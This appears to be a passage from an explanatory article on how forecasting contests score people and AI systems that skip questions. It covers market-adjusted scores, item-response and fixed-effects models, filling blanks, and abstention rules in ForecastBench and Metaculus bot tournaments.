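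The adjustment is fair if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on every kind of question. Dominus checked this with 423,396 forecasts and found that it isn't. The average forecaster's score relative to the market was 0.035 better on questions priced near 50% than on questions priced near 0% or 100%. Someone who answered only the uncertain questions would therefore look better than they are. The difference was 0.013 among strong forecasters, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

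The comparison between people and AI systems has a more serious weakness, because the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220, while the superforecasters had beaten it by 0.0173 on their 57 resolved questions.

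Those leads are comparable only if the market was as hard to beat on the later questions as it was in 2024. If market prices have become more accurate since then, the comparison understates Cassi's skill. The leads could also be due to luck. Each is statistically significant on its own, but neither remains significant after correcting for the 527 entries that Dominus tested.

The institute itself calls the comparison an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time", and it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises a similar objection, though the company has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services.

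Index values from different dates also aren't reliably comparable. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts and their lead over the market hadn't changed. It fell because the market's average error, which ForecastBench adds to everyone's score, had risen by 37%.

### Estimating skill and difficulty together

Without a market price, an analyst can estimate difficulty from the forecasters' own results. Item response theory, the basis of Espinosa and Gardeazabal's exam simulation, can estimate everyone's skill and every question's difficulty at once. In its simplest form, the chance *p* that a person gets a question right follows

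ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = skill − difficulty

Someone whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right, and someone whose skill is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Versions of this model for forecasting replace right and wrong answers with a measure of how accurate each forecast probability was.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) explain in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that item-response models can also estimate how informative each question is. A very easy mathematics problem doesn't help separate average students from excellent ones, but it may separate two weak students. The models can also allow for when a forecast was made, since events usually become easier to predict as they approach. Schuler and colleagues prefer item-response models to Good Judgment Open's accuracy score for measuring skill, and have extended one to handle several forecast updates on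 the same question.

For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed effects model, which is a simpler way to estimate skill and difficulty together. With only two forecasters, the model estimates the gap between them only from questions both answered. If just one of them answered a question and did well, the score could reflect either skill or an easy question.

A third forecaster can link two people who answered none of the same questions. If Ana beats Carl by 0.02 on the questions they both answered, and Carl beats Ben by 0.01 on the questions those two both answered, the model estimates that Ana is 0.03 ahead of Ben. Each link adds its own sampling error, so long chains are less reliable. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they compared GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters entirely through intermediate models.

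Standard item-response models can account for strong forecasters choosing harder questions, but they assume that among people of equal skill, those who skipped a question would have done about as well on it as those who answered.

### Filling the gaps

The simplest way to deal with gaps is to require forecasters to answer every question. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, report that IARPA required the research teams in its tournament, including the Good Judgment Project, to submit a forecast for every open question every day.

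Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project could skip questions, and the project gave them their group's average score for each one they skipped. Its researchers also used measures that did not fill in missing scores. According to Schuler and colleagues, papers by Barbara Mellers and other project members averaged a person's Brier scores over only the days on which that person had an active forecast.

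Another of the project's measures, the standardised Brier score, adjusts for difficulty. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe it as

(forecaster's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The researchers calculated this standardised score for each question and averaged it over the questions a person had answered. Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences on easy questions. Suppose the group's average loss on an easy question is 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Someone with a loss of 0.002 gets a standardised score of −1, the same as someone with a loss of 0.10 on a hard question with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

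Filling a blank with the group's average score assumes that the person would have done as well as average on that question. This helps weak forecasters who answer few questions. Someone who would be 0.05 worse than average on every question but answers only a tenth of them finishes 0.005 behind the average. Someone who answers every question and is 0.01 worse than average finishes 0.01 behind, and so ranks lower despite being the better forecaster.

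### Using question choice as evidence of skill

The methods so far treat blanks as a nuisance, but blanks may also help to identify good forecasters. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) extended a psychometric model of forecasts to include which questions each person chose. Good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and Merkle and colleagues conclude that using these choices alongside the forecasts can improve estimates of skill.

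Suppose, for example, that good forecasters answer 80% of questions, bad ones answer 50%, and the two groups are equally common. If each decision to answer is independent, someone who answered eight out of ten questions has about an 87% chance of being a good forecaster, before anyone looks at their accuracy. For someone who answered five, the chance is about 10%.

People who answer more questions may forecast better because they are more interested or have more time to follow the news, so the relationship doesn't show that answering more questions makes people better forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein list both activity and question choice among possible signs of skill, but stress that such relationships are correlations and are more useful to organisers than to forecasters who want to improve.

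Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could also encourage people to participate, but that may weaken it as a measure of skill. If bad forecasters learn that answering more questions raises their rating, they can also answer 80% of them, and the number of answers would no longer indicate skill. An analyst who refits the model to the new data would find that this relationship has disappeared, but one who keeps the old estimates would reward guessing. The problem is worse with bots, which can easily answer hundreds of questions.

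### A forecaster who answers only with special information

All these methods can go wrong when people choose questions based on what they know. Suppose the crowd forecasts 50% on each of 100 questions and so loses 0.25 on each. A specialist has inside information about ten of them, answers only those and loses 0.01 on each. The specialist would have lost 0.30 on each of the other 90. A generalist answers all 100 and loses 0.20 on each.

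| Method | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Average if both had answered everything | 0.271 | 0.200 |
| Shared questions only | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Average after subtracting the crowd's loss | −0.240 | −0.050 |
| Skill and difficulty estimated together | −0.095 | 0.095 |
| Blanks filled with the crowd's forecast | 0.226 | 0.200 |

Filling the blanks is the only correction that ranks the two correctly, and it still overstates how well the specialist would have done. The other corrections treat the specialist's success on ten questions as a sign of general skill. A rule requiring answers to half of the questions would exclude the specialist. Under a model of question choice, the 90 blanks would count against them, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure general skill but unhelpful to someone who needs the best forecast on those ten questions.

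An analyst can't calculate the 0.30 from the record, or draw a full risk-coverage curve for the specialist, because the specialist never made forecasts on the other questions. Organisers could get some evidence by requiring everyone to answer a small random sample of the questions. On 20 random questions, the specialist would have inside information about two on average, and their expected loss would be 0.271 per question.

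### How contests for AI systems treat blanks

ForecastBench gives entrants little room to abstain. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, explain that each round has 500 questions and entrants have one day to submit their forecasts. A system must submit at least 95% of the forecasts, so it can miss at most 25 in a set of 500.

Metaculus's FutureEval contest permits abstention. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranked them by the sum of their peer scores, as in its other tournaments, so a skipped question counted as zero.

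Bots that skipped many questions ranked much lower than their average scores would suggest.

| Bot | Average peer score | Questions answered | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 288 | 5,442 | 1 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 290 | 5,293 | 2 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 228 | 4,162 | 5 |

Two other bots had average scores high enough for the top five but came 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 questions. Metaculus prefers total scores because they encourage bots to answer more questions, which makes the results less uncertain.

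Metaculus compared bots with people by having ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the bots' questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, leaving out any member who had not answered the question. The bot team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, bots had trailed by 20 points. Both teams forecast the same questions within each contest, so neither result depends on an estimate of question difficulty, unlike ForecastBench's comparison with the superforecasters.
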